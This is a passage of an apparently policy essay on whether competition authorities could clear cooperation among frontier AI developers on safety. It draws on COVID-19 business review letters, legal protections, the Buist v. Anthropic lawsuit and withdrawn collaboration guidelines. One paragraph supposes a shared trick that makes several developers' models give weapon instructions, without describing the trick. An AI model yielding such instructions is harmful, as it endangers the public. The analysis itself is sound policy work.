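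The CMA's recent work on AI has dealt with other subjects. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) reminded companies that consumer protection law applies to such products. In July 2024 it had signed a joint statement on competition in AI with the US and EU authorities, but the statement did not invite companies to submit plans for review. Parliament does not seem to have pressed the CMA to go further, judging by the outline of a recent committee report. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, including mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity, but none of its headings mentions competition law. Legal duties such as incident reporting would reduce developers' need for agreements among themselves.

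The CMA could probably make an offer on AI safety without new legislation. Its green policy is only guidance, and it also published special guidance for companies that cooperated during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the CMA could not simply replace the word "environmental" with "safety" in the existing text.

The CMA would have to define a safety agreement and decide how to treat agreements with mixed motives. The Fairtrade scheme was eligible because one of its objectives was environmental. A similar rule for AI would cover an exchange of information on distillation, but the CMA could refuse to count the revenue the exchange protected as a safety benefit. It should also say whether it would consider a joint delay in releasing models, so that developers know whether to ask and, if so, what evidence to bring.

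The hardest cases could depend on whose benefits the CMA counts. A restrictive agreement normally has to benefit consumers in the markets it affects. For agreements that address climate change, however, the CMA is willing to count the climate benefits to all UK consumers. Developers would want the same treatment for agreements to prevent a catastrophe. But the CMA also asks whether benefits are measurable. Retailers can estimate how much carbon a scheme will save, but nobody can say with much confidence how much a three-month delay would reduce the chance of a disaster. The CMA might have to accept more modest evidence, such as the number of dangerous flaws that joint testing had found before release.

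Market coverage would also be a problem. The CMA was comfortable with the Fairtrade scheme partly because most of the trade would continue outside it, but a safety agreement would not achieve much if it left out most frontier developers. The CMA would therefore have to say which safeguards could make up for a large combined market share. An obvious one is to let each developer make its own release decisions.

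A light-touch review may not be enough to assess technical claims about AI models, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could advise the CMA. The CMA would then need to tell applicants which documents it would share with the institute and which technical details it would omit from the published advice.

The offer would also have to specify when the developers must come back to the CMA. For the Fairtrade scheme, the main trigger was growth in market coverage. For AI, it might be a new participant or a switch from testing released models to testing unreleased ones. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but it would work only if the CMA also committed to a deadline for its answers. Otherwise, the advice on one generation of models could expire before the developers had an answer about the next.

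## What did the COVID-19 emergency show about fast clearance?

In 2020 the US Justice Department cleared several pandemic plans in about a week each, although an ordinary business review letter takes months. The European Commission answered two requests at least as quickly. Most of these plans were meant to make or deliver more of something scarce, often because a government had asked for help. An agreement to slow AI development would instead limit supply, but shared safety testing is more like the pandemic plans.

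### The seven-day procedure

The Antitrust Division and the FTC's Bureau of Competition announced their fast procedure on 24 March 2020, according to Lathrop GPM's *Antitrust Division’s Expedited Review of Business Conduct Related to COVID-19*. President Trump had declared a national emergency eleven days earlier. The Department of Justice told the press that the agencies would resolve requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the information they needed. In their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, the agencies promised only to "aim" for this. Arnold & Porter (2020) warned that the agencies often ask for more information, so a company was unlikely to have its answer within seven days of first contacting them.

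The Division asked for much less paperwork than usual. A company sent an email explaining how its plan related to COVID-19, who would take part, which products it covered, and where and for how long it would apply. It attached any contracts, named the main expected customers and shared what it knew about competing suppliers. The company could answer further questions by email or, if the Division agreed, orally. A favourable answer lasted only a year, but the company could ask the Division to renew it. The FTC kept its normal requirements and also asked companies to explain how their plans related to the pandemic.

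The agencies also tried to make some requests unnecessary by listing kinds of cooperation that they normally considered lawful, such as joint research and sharing technical know-how without company-specific prices, wages, output or costs. But they warned that they would pursue companies that used the pandemic to fix prices or divide up markets.

The Division already had an expedited procedure for hurricanes, which the Justice Department listed on its website in March 2020 next to the new one for COVID-19.

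### Six letters in ten months

According to the Department of Justice, the plasma companies' letter of January 2021 was the sixth under the procedure. All six were favourable. The FTC offered the same speed, but Albert and colleagues' list of its health-care antitrust opinions includes none from 2020.

| Recipient | Request and answer | Days | What the companies planned | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
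| McKesson and four other medical distributors | 30 March to 4 April 2020 | 5 | Help federal agencies find, import and distribute protective equipment and medicines | Sensitive information goes only to the government. The companies do not use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce output, and they dissolve it afterwards |
| AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor | 14 to 20 April 2020 | 6 | Distribute medicines from the federal stockpile and supply data on shortages | The same, and no help to the government on price terms |
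| National Pork Producers Council | 8 to 15 May 2020 | 7 | Help the government organise the killing of hogs that farmers could not sell, and share advice on methods | Each farmer decides alone how many hogs to kill. Members do not discuss prices |
| Eli Lilly and five other companies developing antibody treatments | 15 to 23 July 2020 | 8 | Exchange information about factories and raw materials | No exchange of costs or prices. Each company decides alone how much capacity to offer |
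| ecoHair Braiders Association | Answered 27 October 2020 | Unknown | Advise hair braiders on working safely | Advice is voluntary. Members do not exchange prices or capacity |
| Four plasma companies | 5 to 12 January 2021 | 7 | Help a federal agency write quality standards for plasma | The companies share only technical information, and talk to each other only with an official present |

The table counts days from the date of the request to the date of the answer, so it leaves out any earlier talks. The Division's answer to the pork producers says in a footnote that their request was dated 3 May, but the request itself is dated 8 May. The Division may have seen an earlier version. It took eight days to answer the antibody companies but may still have met its target, because it may have received the last of the information after 15 July. The Division decided that a seven-day review was not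 appropriate for the hair braiders.

The Division could move quickly partly because its lawyers were already watching some of the work. The Department of Justice's letter to McKesson and four other distributors (2020) refers to the "direct and continuing observations of Antitrust Division personnel", who regularly attended meetings about medical supplies. The Division also saved time by reusing much of its reasoning from that letter in the Department of Justice's letter to AmerisourceBergen (2020), since AmerisourceBergen's plan overlapped heavily with McKesson's.

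The two groups of drug and equipment distributors, the antibody companies and the hair braiders had all started some of their plans, so the Division also waived its rule against reviewing conduct that has already begun. It acknowledged that its fast reviews were "necessarily less thorough" than ordinary ones and limited its answers to conduct arising directly from the pandemic.

### Cooperation under government direction

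The distributors had an unusually strong legal position because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department had asked them to cooperate in addressing shortages of masks, gowns and other equipment. In one project, the government organised flights to bring supplies from abroad faster than ships could.

The Department of Justice said it would not challenge such cooperation if an agreement with a federal agency or a clearly defined federal policy compelled it, and if a federal agency supervised it. Courts had already extended the government's immunity from antitrust law to private companies in that position. The distributors sometimes had to talk without an official on the call. The Department applied the rule of reason to those conversations and relied on the distributors' safeguards.

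AmerisourceBergen also agreed to give FEMA detailed data for a tool that would map medicine supplies across the country. The company expected FEMA to return only general findings to the distributors, such as which areas had shortages. A government body could likewise be the neutral recipient of AI developers' safety findings.

The plasma companies' plan was closer to a common safety standard. The four companies competed to make treatments from plasma, including plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency, wanted blood banks to collect plasma in a way that suited all four. According to the Department of Justice's letter to the plasma companies (2021), BARDA would write a draft and each company would comment privately. BARDA would then merge the comments, so that no company had to show its requirements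 to its rivals. If the companies needed to meet, a BARDA official and lawyers would attend, and BARDA would make the final decisions.

The Division warned that sharing even purely technical information can sometimes help companies collude on "the upper bounds of quality". It saw no such danger here, partly because drug regulations already determined most of the standard. Frontier AI developers are less regulated, so that reason would apply less to them. If they wrote a common safety test by themselves, they could agree on a maximum amount of testing as well as a minimum. Agreeing on a maximum would be harder if a government agency wrote the test and the developers only commented on it.

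### Sharing information about capacity

The antibody companies wanted to tell one another how much they could produce, information that competitors should normally keep to themselves. But nobody yet knew which COVID-19 treatment would work, and preparing a factory to make a particular antibody could take several months. The companies wanted to know in advance where suitable capacity was, so that those with successful treatments could use it.

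The Department of Justice's letter to Eli Lilly and five other companies (2020) cites an estimate that the United States would need at least 25 million antibody doses, almost half the total sold there in 2019. No single manufacturer could have supplied that many, so the Division concluded that the exchange would probably increase output. It was also reassured that each company would decide for itself how much capacity to offer and would reveal only that amount, not its total capacity.

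The companies also left research and development out of the exchange, so each still had a reason to develop the best treatment it could. AI developers who tested one another's unreleased models would find it harder to keep research and development out.

### Two plans that might have reduced supply

The pork producers' plan looks most like an agreement to cut output. Outbreaks among workers had closed processing plants, and by 29 April 2020 about 44% of US pork-processing capacity was out of use, according to the National Pork Producers Council's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020). The hogs kept growing, and nobody would buy those above about 330 pounds because they were too big for the plants' equipment. The council expected farmers would have to kill about 700,000 a week. It wanted to help the US Department of Agriculture organise the killing and to advise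 farmers on humane methods.

Under the plan described in the Department of Justice's letter to the National Pork Producers Council (2020), each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill, and the plan would cover only hogs that the plant closures had made unsellable. The council argued that the supply of marketable hogs would therefore not fall. The Division did not clear a joint decision to reduce supply, although *Clearance to Reduce Capacity May Not Be Clearance to Raise Prices*, by Ondeck, Ingrassia and colleagues, describes the request as an inquiry about reducing supply. The Division also said it would have "serious concerns" if meat processors or others in the industry coordinated to restrict output.

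A hair braiders' association planned to publish safety advice that could temporarily reduce output. Several braiders often work on one customer at once, so keeping their distance from one another would mean offering fewer appointments. In the Department of Justice's letter to the ecoHair Braiders Association (2020), the Antitrust Division accepted the possible reduction because the advice was voluntary and might help salons reopen sooner. The association had about 350 members, fewer than 10% of the braiders in Minnesota and fewer than 1% in any other state. The Division gave no opinion on whether the safety measures were adequate.

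### The European comfort letters

On 8 April 2020 the European Commission published a temporary framework for cooperation on "essential scarce products and services", WilmerHale reports. The Commission set up a mailbox for companies seeking advice on their plans and soon received a few requests, according to Kramer Levin.

The European Commission's comfort letter (2020) to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, is dated the same day as the framework, two days after the submission it answers. Morgan Lewis calls it the Commission's first such letter in almost 20 years. It covered hospital medicines for COVID-19 patients. An article on JD Supra explains that manufacturers could work together to switch or increase production, and to rebalance it where there was too much of one medicine and too little of another. Rebalancing might mean making less of a medicine, so in that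 respect the Commission was more permissive than the Division. The two-day turnaround is a poor guide to how fast the Commission could review an unfamiliar plan because, according to Hausfeld's *The European Commission’s comfort letters*, it had requested the cooperation itself and would help steer it.

The second letter also cleared something the European Commission had sponsored, an online event for vaccine manufacturers on 29 and 31 March 2021. The organisers wanted to introduce vaccine developers to companies with spare capacity or raw materials, and some attendees would be direct competitors. The Commission's comfort letter to the organisers (2021) is dated 25 March, six days after their first recorded contact about the event and four days before it began.

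The UK CMA's pandemic guidance could help many companies at once, but each still had to judge whether its own plan fit the guidance.

### How the procedures ended

The US letters expired after a year unless the Division renewed them, so the last one would have expired in January 2022. The joint statement has no end date, and the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission still had it online after an update in May 2025. It would not help an AI developer, because every request under it has to relate to COVID-19.

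The European framework was to apply until the Commission withdrew it, once the exceptional circumstances ended. The vaccine letter covered a single event, so it had no further use after that event. The Commission's permanent notice of October 2022 sets no deadline for answers.

Neither the United States nor the EU adopted its emergency COVID-19 timetable for general use. When the Justice Department's Antitrust Division revived business reviews in July 2026, it did not announce a fast track for AI.

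### Whether the letters made a difference

The vaccine event is the best evidence that a quick answer was useful. *COVID-19 vaccines upscale production matchmaking event* (Allan, 2021) reports that more than 300 companies from 26 EU member states took part. The European Commission later called the event successful and planned another for COVID-19 treatments. Companies might have stayed away if they had feared a fine for talking to competitors, but attendance does not show how many companies would have come without the letter, or how many extra doses they later made.

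The American evidence is more ambiguous. Four of the six applicants had begun cooperating before they received an answer, so fear of antitrust law had not stopped them entirely. The letters may have persuaded them to continue or do more. Six letters is also a small number for an emergency that disrupted almost every industry. Some companies probably relied on the joint statement or their own lawyers, and others may have gone ahead because officials had asked them to. It is hard to tell from this evidence how many useful plans companies would have abandoned without a fast procedure.

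### How far the comparison with AI goes

The medical distributors promised not to use their collaboration to "increase prices, reduce output, reduce quality", a promise that AI developers who agreed to a slowdown could not make.

Plenty of customers would pay for a powerful model with a dangerous flaw, whereas nobody would buy the overweight hogs. That difference weakens any argument they might make that the two are alike because neither is fit for sale.

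The hair braiders' letter is more helpful to developers who want to be cautious. An industry body could publish advice on how long to test a new model before release, even if following it would delay some products, and let each developer decide whether to follow it. The Division would still scrutinize such advice more closely than the braiders', because so few companies train frontier models.

Shared safety testing fits the pandemic letters much better. It need not restrict what anyone sells, and it can be technical, voluntary and supervised by a government body, as the plasma companies' work was. It could also bring safe products to market sooner if working together helped companies find flaws faster.

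The pandemic plans were also temporary. The pork producers expected theirs to last up to about six months, and the distributors promised to dissolve their collaboration and notify the Division in writing when the shortages ended. The risks from more capable AI have no comparable end, because each new generation of models can create new risks. A pause to fix a particular flaw could have a clear end, but a pause until AI is safe could last indefinitely.

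### Should there be a fast procedure for AI incidents?

An AI incident could easily move faster than the pandemic procedure did. The Division issued its first COVID-19 letter 22 days after the president declared an emergency, and the procedure did not exist for the first half of that time. Several AI developers might learn that the same trick makes all their models give instructions for a weapon. They would want to compare details, test a repair on one another's models and switch off the affected feature until the repair works. They may have only a few days before many people know the trick.

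Most of that response might not need advance clearance, since each developer can switch off its own feature and the US agencies' policy on cyber threats probably covers sharing a description of the attack. But if all the developers promise one another to keep the feature off, their lawyers may want an answer from the Division first. A standing procedure would tell them whom to contact and what to send. It could also accept plans already under way, as the pandemic procedure did, since companies in an emergency often have to act before finishing the paperwork.

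However, the Division would know much less about an AI incident than it did about medical supplies. Its lawyers had watched the distributors at work for some time, and federal agencies could confirm which supplies were scarce. With AI, the lawyers might have to respond within a week, relying on the developers' account of a technical danger, while the Division is short of experienced staff.

Companies could also stretch the definition of an incident. A pandemic is easy to recognise, but a developer that has fallen behind would have a reason to call a rival's new model an emergency. An independent body would have to confirm the danger before the fast procedure applied, which would use up some of the time the procedure was meant to save.

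Even a justified emergency collaboration can leave companies too friendly afterwards. When the Division cleared the medical distributors' plan, Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) asked whether concentrated markets would learn to coordinate more easily after the crisis. Frontier AI is also highly concentrated, and its incidents may recur. Engineers and lawyers who handled several incidents together would get to know their rivals' plans and habits well, even if they never discussed prices.

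These objections are good reasons to keep a fast procedure narrow, but they don't rule one out. It could cover only sharing findings, testing repairs and briefly suspending a dangerous feature, and its answers could expire after a few weeks instead of a year. Developers could make a quick answer more likely by asking for an ordinary letter on a joint incident plan before anything went wrong. In an emergency, the Division would then have to review only what had changed, much as it did when AmerisourceBergen followed McKesson.

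## How much legal protection does a letter give?

A favourable letter protects companies mainly against the agency that wrote it. In the United States, it does not protect them against private plaintiffs, who file most antitrust suits. The four consumers who brought *Buist v. Anthropic* could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved everything the companies did.

### The agency that wrote the letter

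If the Antitrust Division sues after a favourable letter and asks only for an injunction, the companies have to end their plan but pay nothing for what they have already done. But the federal government also buys AI models, and like any other customer it can sue for three times its losses. The Division's regulation doesn't rule out such a claim for the period before the Division changed its position. An opinion from the FTC's commissioners would protect the companies better, but the FTC (2011) told applicants that most of its opinions come from staff.

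Executives will care more about criminal charges. If the Division broke with its past practice and prosecuted them over a plan it had accepted, they could argue that they had relied on official advice. This defence comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which a government should not punish people for doing what its officials told them was lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions, because the commission had led them to believe they had a right to refuse. In 1973 the Court ruled that a chemical company accused of discharging waste into a river should have been allowed to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it.

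The defence only partly fits a business review letter. A defendant normally has to show that an official described the conduct as lawful and that it was reasonable to believe the official, but in a business review letter the Division states only its present intentions. A judge might still think it unfair to imprison somebody for carrying out a plan that the Division had read and accepted. The argument is weaker in civil cases because US courts very rarely let a company use officials' earlier statements to block a suit by the government.

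Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal antitrust crime, which is longer than a presidential term, so one administration can prosecute conduct that its predecessor accepted. Morrison Foerster warns that the Division may change its views under new leadership. A letter can still survive a change of president. Institutional Shareholder Services, the proxy adviser, kept its 1987 letter for almost four decades and through seven such changes. For much of that time, few people outside finance had a reason to care about proxy advice. The next head of the Division would give much more attention to a letter that let the largest AI companies work together.

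### Changed and undisclosed facts

Companies can also lose their protection, even without deceiving anyone, by departing from the plan they described, because a letter covers only that plan. For example, two developers might get a letter for a monthly exchange of test results on models they have already released. Their engineers might then find it more useful to talk on the phone about models they are still training. The letter would not cover those calls, which an enforcer would want to know about more than any other part of the cooperation. The facts can also change while the companies follow their plan exactly. If two of the five developers outside a scheme go out of business, the scheme covers more of the market than the Division expected.

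An undisclosed fact is more damaging because the companies may never have had the protection they thought they had. Joint applicants therefore depend on one another's honesty. If one developer hid documents showing that it wanted the exchange in order to learn its rivals' release dates, the Division could argue that disclosure was incomplete, and the other applicants might lose their protection too. Before applying, the applicants would do well to agree on who checks the submission and what happens if one of them has left something out.

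### Other federal agencies and the states

A letter from the Justice Department does not bind the FTC. The FTC also enforces its own ban on "unfair methods of competition," which covers some conduct the Sherman Act does not. The two agencies are unlikely to contradict each other openly, because they divide cases between them and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of both. But a president who turned against an AI safety agreement could turn both agencies against it at once.

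A business review letter is of limited use before other federal regulators. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), nobody may present one to mean that the Division sees "no anticompetitive consequences warranting agency consideration". For example, developers who needed a regulator's approval for a shared data centre could not offer their letter as proof that the project was harmless to competition. Requesting a letter also doesn't excuse companies from reporting large mergers and acquisitions to the government in advance. Developers who set up a jointly owned testing company might have to file such a report even if they had requested a letter.

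State attorneys general can sue even when a federal agency has formally approved a deal. In 1988 the FTC allowed American Stores to buy a rival supermarket chain, Lucky Stores, on condition that it sold some of its shops, but California sued anyway. In *California v. American Stores Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could order the company to break up the merger in a suit like California's. American Stores had a negotiated settlement with the FTC, which is much more formal than a business review letter.

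Many state attorneys general also belong to the party that opposes the president, and some may be more inclined to challenge an agreement if its letter is closely associated with the White House. Before they start, developers could show their plan to the states most likely to object. California would be an obvious choice, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based there. An informal conversation would not bind the state, but it might reveal an objection while the developers could still change the plan.

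### What a court would make of a letter

When the Antitrust Division sues, it has to prove its case to a federal judge, who examines the matter "without deference to the Division's views" (US Department of Justice, 2018). Companies that receive an unfavourable letter could therefore go ahead with their plan and win in court, though few would want to try. Companies with a favourable letter could also lose a suit brought by another plaintiff.

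The reasoning in a letter may still help the companies. If the Division explains why the data in an exchange could not affect prices, a judge may find the explanation persuasive. The reasoning could be most useful where the judge must choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, because it would show that experienced enforcers saw possible benefits in the plan. But a judge who heard evidence from both sides would know much more than the Division, which relied on the companies' description.

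In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices pointed out that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a specific way to get approval and the companies had not used it. AI companies that coordinate because somebody in the White House seems to favour it would be in a similar position. A business review letter is more formal than such encouragement, but Congress has not given the Division power to grant immunity through one.

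### Authorities abroad

An American letter has no legal force in Europe. The European Commission and the CMA apply their own law to agreements that affect their markets, wherever the companies made them. European private claims are a smaller threat than American ones in one respect, because claimants generally recover their losses rather than three times that amount.

Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so a careful group would want answers from several authorities and might have to wait for the slowest before starting. The group would also have to describe its plan consistently. If it stressed to US authorities that each company decides independently, but stressed to EU authorities that the companies' joint commitments are strong, a plaintiff could compare the two published letters and point out the inconsistency.

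### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Private plaintiffs can act quickly. The complaint in *Buist* came six days after the main events it describes. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They have asked for a jury.

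The lawsuit makes a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly restricts both output and quality. Stan notes that they don't allege the companies' safety concerns are fake, and Huamani adds that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". This framing is shrewd because safety alone does not justify a restraint, so the plaintiffs can concede that AI is dangerous and still win.

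The plaintiffs cite public statements and private contacts as evidence of an agreement. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports an allegation that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

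Neither the public nor the private evidence is conclusive. Agreeing with an essay is different from promising a competitor to follow it. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough on its own. The strongest public evidence may be the allegation that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed the company to the first step of Amodei's plan. The private meetings could support the claim, but the companies may have discussed how to test models without mentioning a delay. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the others. The confirmation of joint work did not mention the company, and the main evidence that it agreed to anything appears to be a post in which Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

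Harm may be even harder to prove than agreement. Antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price that rose, but these subscribers pay what they paid before. They claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", arguing that the companies sell subscriptions partly on the promise of steady improvement, so a customer who gets slower improvement for the same monthly fee has overpaid. An expert would have to estimate how good each model would have become without the agreement, which nobody can observe, and then what the difference was worth to a subscriber. A developer could also have slowed down for its own reasons, such as a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

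Levine reports that the plaintiffs also admit that an agreement made in September had not yet affected any product when they sued, because models take months to develop. They argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. That may be enough for an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss, but damages require a loss that has happened. An injunction would matter more for safety. The companies could probably afford the damages, but an injunction could end their cooperation, and a broad one could also end parts of it that would have been lawful on their own.

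When Levine described the case on 3 October, the defendants had received the complaint but had not responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other defendants' on 15 October. No court had approved the case as a class action or tested any of the allegations. The magistrate judge, Nathanael Cousins, was to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

### What a letter would have changed in *Buist*

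A favourable letter would have weakened one part of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs use the companies' doubts about legality against them, including Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies with a letter could have shown that they took their doubts to an enforcer and followed its advice. That would not have helped them under the per se rule, but under the rule of reason a court may consider an agreement's purpose when judging its likely effects.

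In another respect, a letter could have helped the plaintiffs. The companies' best defence may be that they never agreed on anything. To get a letter, they would have had to describe an agreement in a request that the public could read. That would have given the plaintiffs written proof of an agreement, which they now have to infer from an essay and some social media posts. Asking for a letter therefore makes sense for companies that have an agreement and believe it is lawful, but much less sense for those that intend to deny having one.

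The Division would probably not have cleared a joint slowdown, but it might have cleared the working group if the participants had exchanged only safety findings and each company had made its own release decisions. The companies could then have argued that their meetings followed an approved plan and that their leaders' public statements were only opinions. That would have made it harder for the plaintiffs to present the meetings and statements as parts of a single account.

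However, the Division began inviting requests again only in July, the month in which the group allegedly started to meet, so the group would have had to postpone its meetings until it had an answer. Amodei's essay would probably have been out by then.

### Protection that would stop a private suit

According to Stan's summary, the plaintiffs respond to the talk of a waiver by saying that none exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act. Either an exemption or a legal requirement would protect the companies much more strongly than a letter.

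An act of Congress could bar antitrust suits by private plaintiffs as well as by the federal agencies. It would have to address state antitrust law explicitly, or companies exempt from the Sherman Act might still face similar claims under California's statute. It would also be harder to undo than a letter, since a new head of the Antitrust Division could not repeal it. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for an exemption, according to Huamani.

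The government could instead compel and supervise the cooperation, so that developers shared its immunity from antitrust law. Developers would lose some control, because a government agency would decide what they had to do, but they would have a much better defense if a consumer accused them of making a private deal.

Amodei made a more modest proposal, in which the government would only have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", not take part in the companies' discussions. If Congress passed the waiver as a law, it could bind the courts, but if the Justice Department issued it alone, it would amount to a promise about the Department's own enforcement, and consumers could still sue.

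## What happened to the general US guidelines on cooperation between rivals?

The FTC and DOJ's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how the agencies would judge joint projects between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign of a draft.

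General guidelines matter because few companies ask for individual advice. A company can consult guidelines without waiting for an answer, handing over documents or letting the public see its plan. When the agencies proposed their guidelines in 1999, FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky said they would "help businesses to assess the antitrust implications of collaborative arrangements with rivals". The guidelines did not bind courts or private plaintiffs, but they let lawyers predict what the enforcers would look for.

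### How the agencies judged a joint project

The agencies first considered whether an agreement was of a type that is illegal per se, such as price fixing. They would still apply the rule of reason to such an agreement if it was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. The companies had to combine money, technology or other assets to achieve something they could not achieve separately, and merely coordinating their decisions was not enough.

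The FTC and DOJ gave the example of two of the only three makers of carburettors, an engine part, agreeing that one will supply carburettors for even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered ones. This saves them design and retooling costs, but they combine none of their operations, so the agencies would probably treat the agreement as illegal per se. An agreement between two AI developers to take turns releasing new models, so that each had longer to test its own, would be very similar.

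For other agreements, the agencies asked whether the agreement would give the companies more ability or incentive to raise prices or reduce output, quality, service or innovation. They began with the agreement's purpose and any harm it had already done. They could clear it quickly if the companies plainly lacked market power, or challenge it quickly if the harm was obvious. In less clear cases, they calculated market shares and assessed how much competition would remain. They were less concerned about a short project whose members could still compete outside it, kept control of their own assets and had safeguards against leaking sensitive information. They also considered whether new competitors might enter the market.

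The agencies considered the benefits only if harm still seemed likely. The companies had to support the benefits they claimed with evidence the agencies could check, and a benefit did not count if a practical and much less restrictive plan would have achieved something similar. The agencies also gave less weight to delayed benefits because they are harder to predict. That would have been a serious problem for a safety agreement whose main benefit was a lower chance of a future disaster.

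The agencies thought most joint research was good for competition. One of their main worries was that the partners might slow their research down, and they thought harm more likely where only companies with special assets could do the work, which fairly describes frontier AI. But they also thought rivals would find it hard to enforce an agreement to slow down, because companies often do research in secret. Mutual testing of unreleased models would make such an agreement easier to enforce, since each developer would learn how far the others had got.

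The guidelines did not cover harm from standard-setting or harm to companies outside a project, so a small developer would have found little in them about a safety test that its larger rivals had agreed on but that it could not afford.

### The safety zones

The guidelines contained two safe harbours, which the agencies called "safety zones". Under one of them, the agencies would not normally challenge a project if the participants and their joint venture together held no more than 20% of each market the project might affect. Two companies with 6% each and a joint venture with 3% would qualify, with a total of 15%. If a third company with 6% joined, the total would rise to 21% and the project would no longer qualify.

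The other zone covered research. The agencies would not normally object to a project's effect on competition in innovation if at least three independent research efforts outside it were close substitutes. Those rivals needed the right specialised assets and a reason to do the research, and the agencies would look at their funding, skilled staff, timing and ability to bring a product to market. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se or obviously harmful. A project outside both zones could still be lawful.

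OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too large to have used the market-share zone together. The research zone might have been more useful. If two of them had jointly studied how to detect deception in AI models, they could have pointed to other laboratories doing similar work. They could not have done so if every frontier developer had joined, because no independent rivals would have remained.

### Two withdrawals

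The agencies had another popular safe harbour in their policy statements on health care. Statement 6, in the 1996 version, covered exchanges of price and cost information between competitors. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, an exchange qualified if:

- an independent third party collected the data
- the data was more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed
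- no company supplied more than 25% of the data
- the results appeared only in aggregated form.

Companies far outside health care used these conditions. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) recalled relying on Statement 6 for nearly three decades "across a broad swath of industries". The expert relied on it more than on the 2000 guidelines, whose treatment was "murkier". The Justice Department withdrew its safety zones for information exchanges in February 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*, and the FTC abandoned the health-care statements later that year.

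On 11 December 2024 the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines as well. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2, with the Democrats in favour. One reason, according to Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, was that courts had since decided important cases on cooperation between competitors. Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner, listed five such cases, along with older policies that the guidelines had relied on, including the health-care statements. The agencies also said that the guidelines failed to account for AI and algorithmic pricing and "risk creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024).

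Both Republican commissioners dissented. Ferguson accepted that the FTC should revisit its guidance from time to time but objected to its doing so "a mere 40 days" before a new president took office (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). Holyoak complained that the majority had offered no replacement and left businesses "grasping in the dark" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024).

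The majority's argument that the guidelines were outdated is stronger than its objection about statutes. Guidelines from 2000 could hardly deal with algorithmic pricing, and even *Comments of TechFreedom* (Sayyed, 2026), a submission from a technology think tank that wants safe harbours, agrees that they were out of date. As ICLE replies to the objection about statutes, the safety zones only told companies which cases the agencies would normally not bring, and antitrust law does not forbid such guidance.

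At least one of the newer court decisions was consistent with the guidelines. In *United States v. American Airlines* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against an alliance between American and JetBlue. The court rejected the airlines' claimed benefits because the airlines had no reliable evidence for them and could have achieved them by less restrictive means. The guidelines, which the agencies published in 2000, set out much the same test.

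The agencies told companies to consult statutes and court decisions instead. They also cautioned that the withdrawal did not change how they would scrutinise cooperation, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. Lawyers could therefore assume that much of the old reasoning still applied, but they could no longer promise clients that a collaboration was safe because the participants' combined market share was 20% or less.

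### The 2026 inquiry

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. He now said that the previous leadership had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", ignoring the reasons it had published. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, called a replacement "key to promoting certainty".

The agencies asked which topics, technologies and business models needed guidance, and which developments they should consider. The examples in the FTC's announcement include joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and the sharing of information and data, but not AI safety. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) gives the docket number as ATR-2026-0001 and the deadline for comments as 24 April. Some comments are dated as late as 21 May, so the agencies probably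 extended the deadline.

### What commenters wanted for AI

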